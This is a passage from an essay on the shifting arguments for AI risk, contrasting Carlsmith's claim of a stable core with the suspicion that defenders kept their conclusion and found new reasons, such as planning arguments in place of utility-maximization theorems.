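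This also applies to the complaint that the arguments for AI risk have shifted over the years. Carlsmith replies that their basic thrust has stayed much the same. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks defenders have changed their conclusion, but it is less helpful to someone who suspects they kept the conclusion and looked for new reasons. To answer that suspicion, a defender has to show that the newer arguments, such as those about planning, are sound without the theorems they replaced.

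The questioner on LessWrong rejected utility maximization, listed the other grounds for worry, and said what they still expected to happen. Readers could therefore check those grounds fairly easily, without wondering whether the conclusion still partly relied on the old argument. A defender who switches from the theorems to planning when criticized, and later goes back to the theorems, has not made the conclusion more robust.
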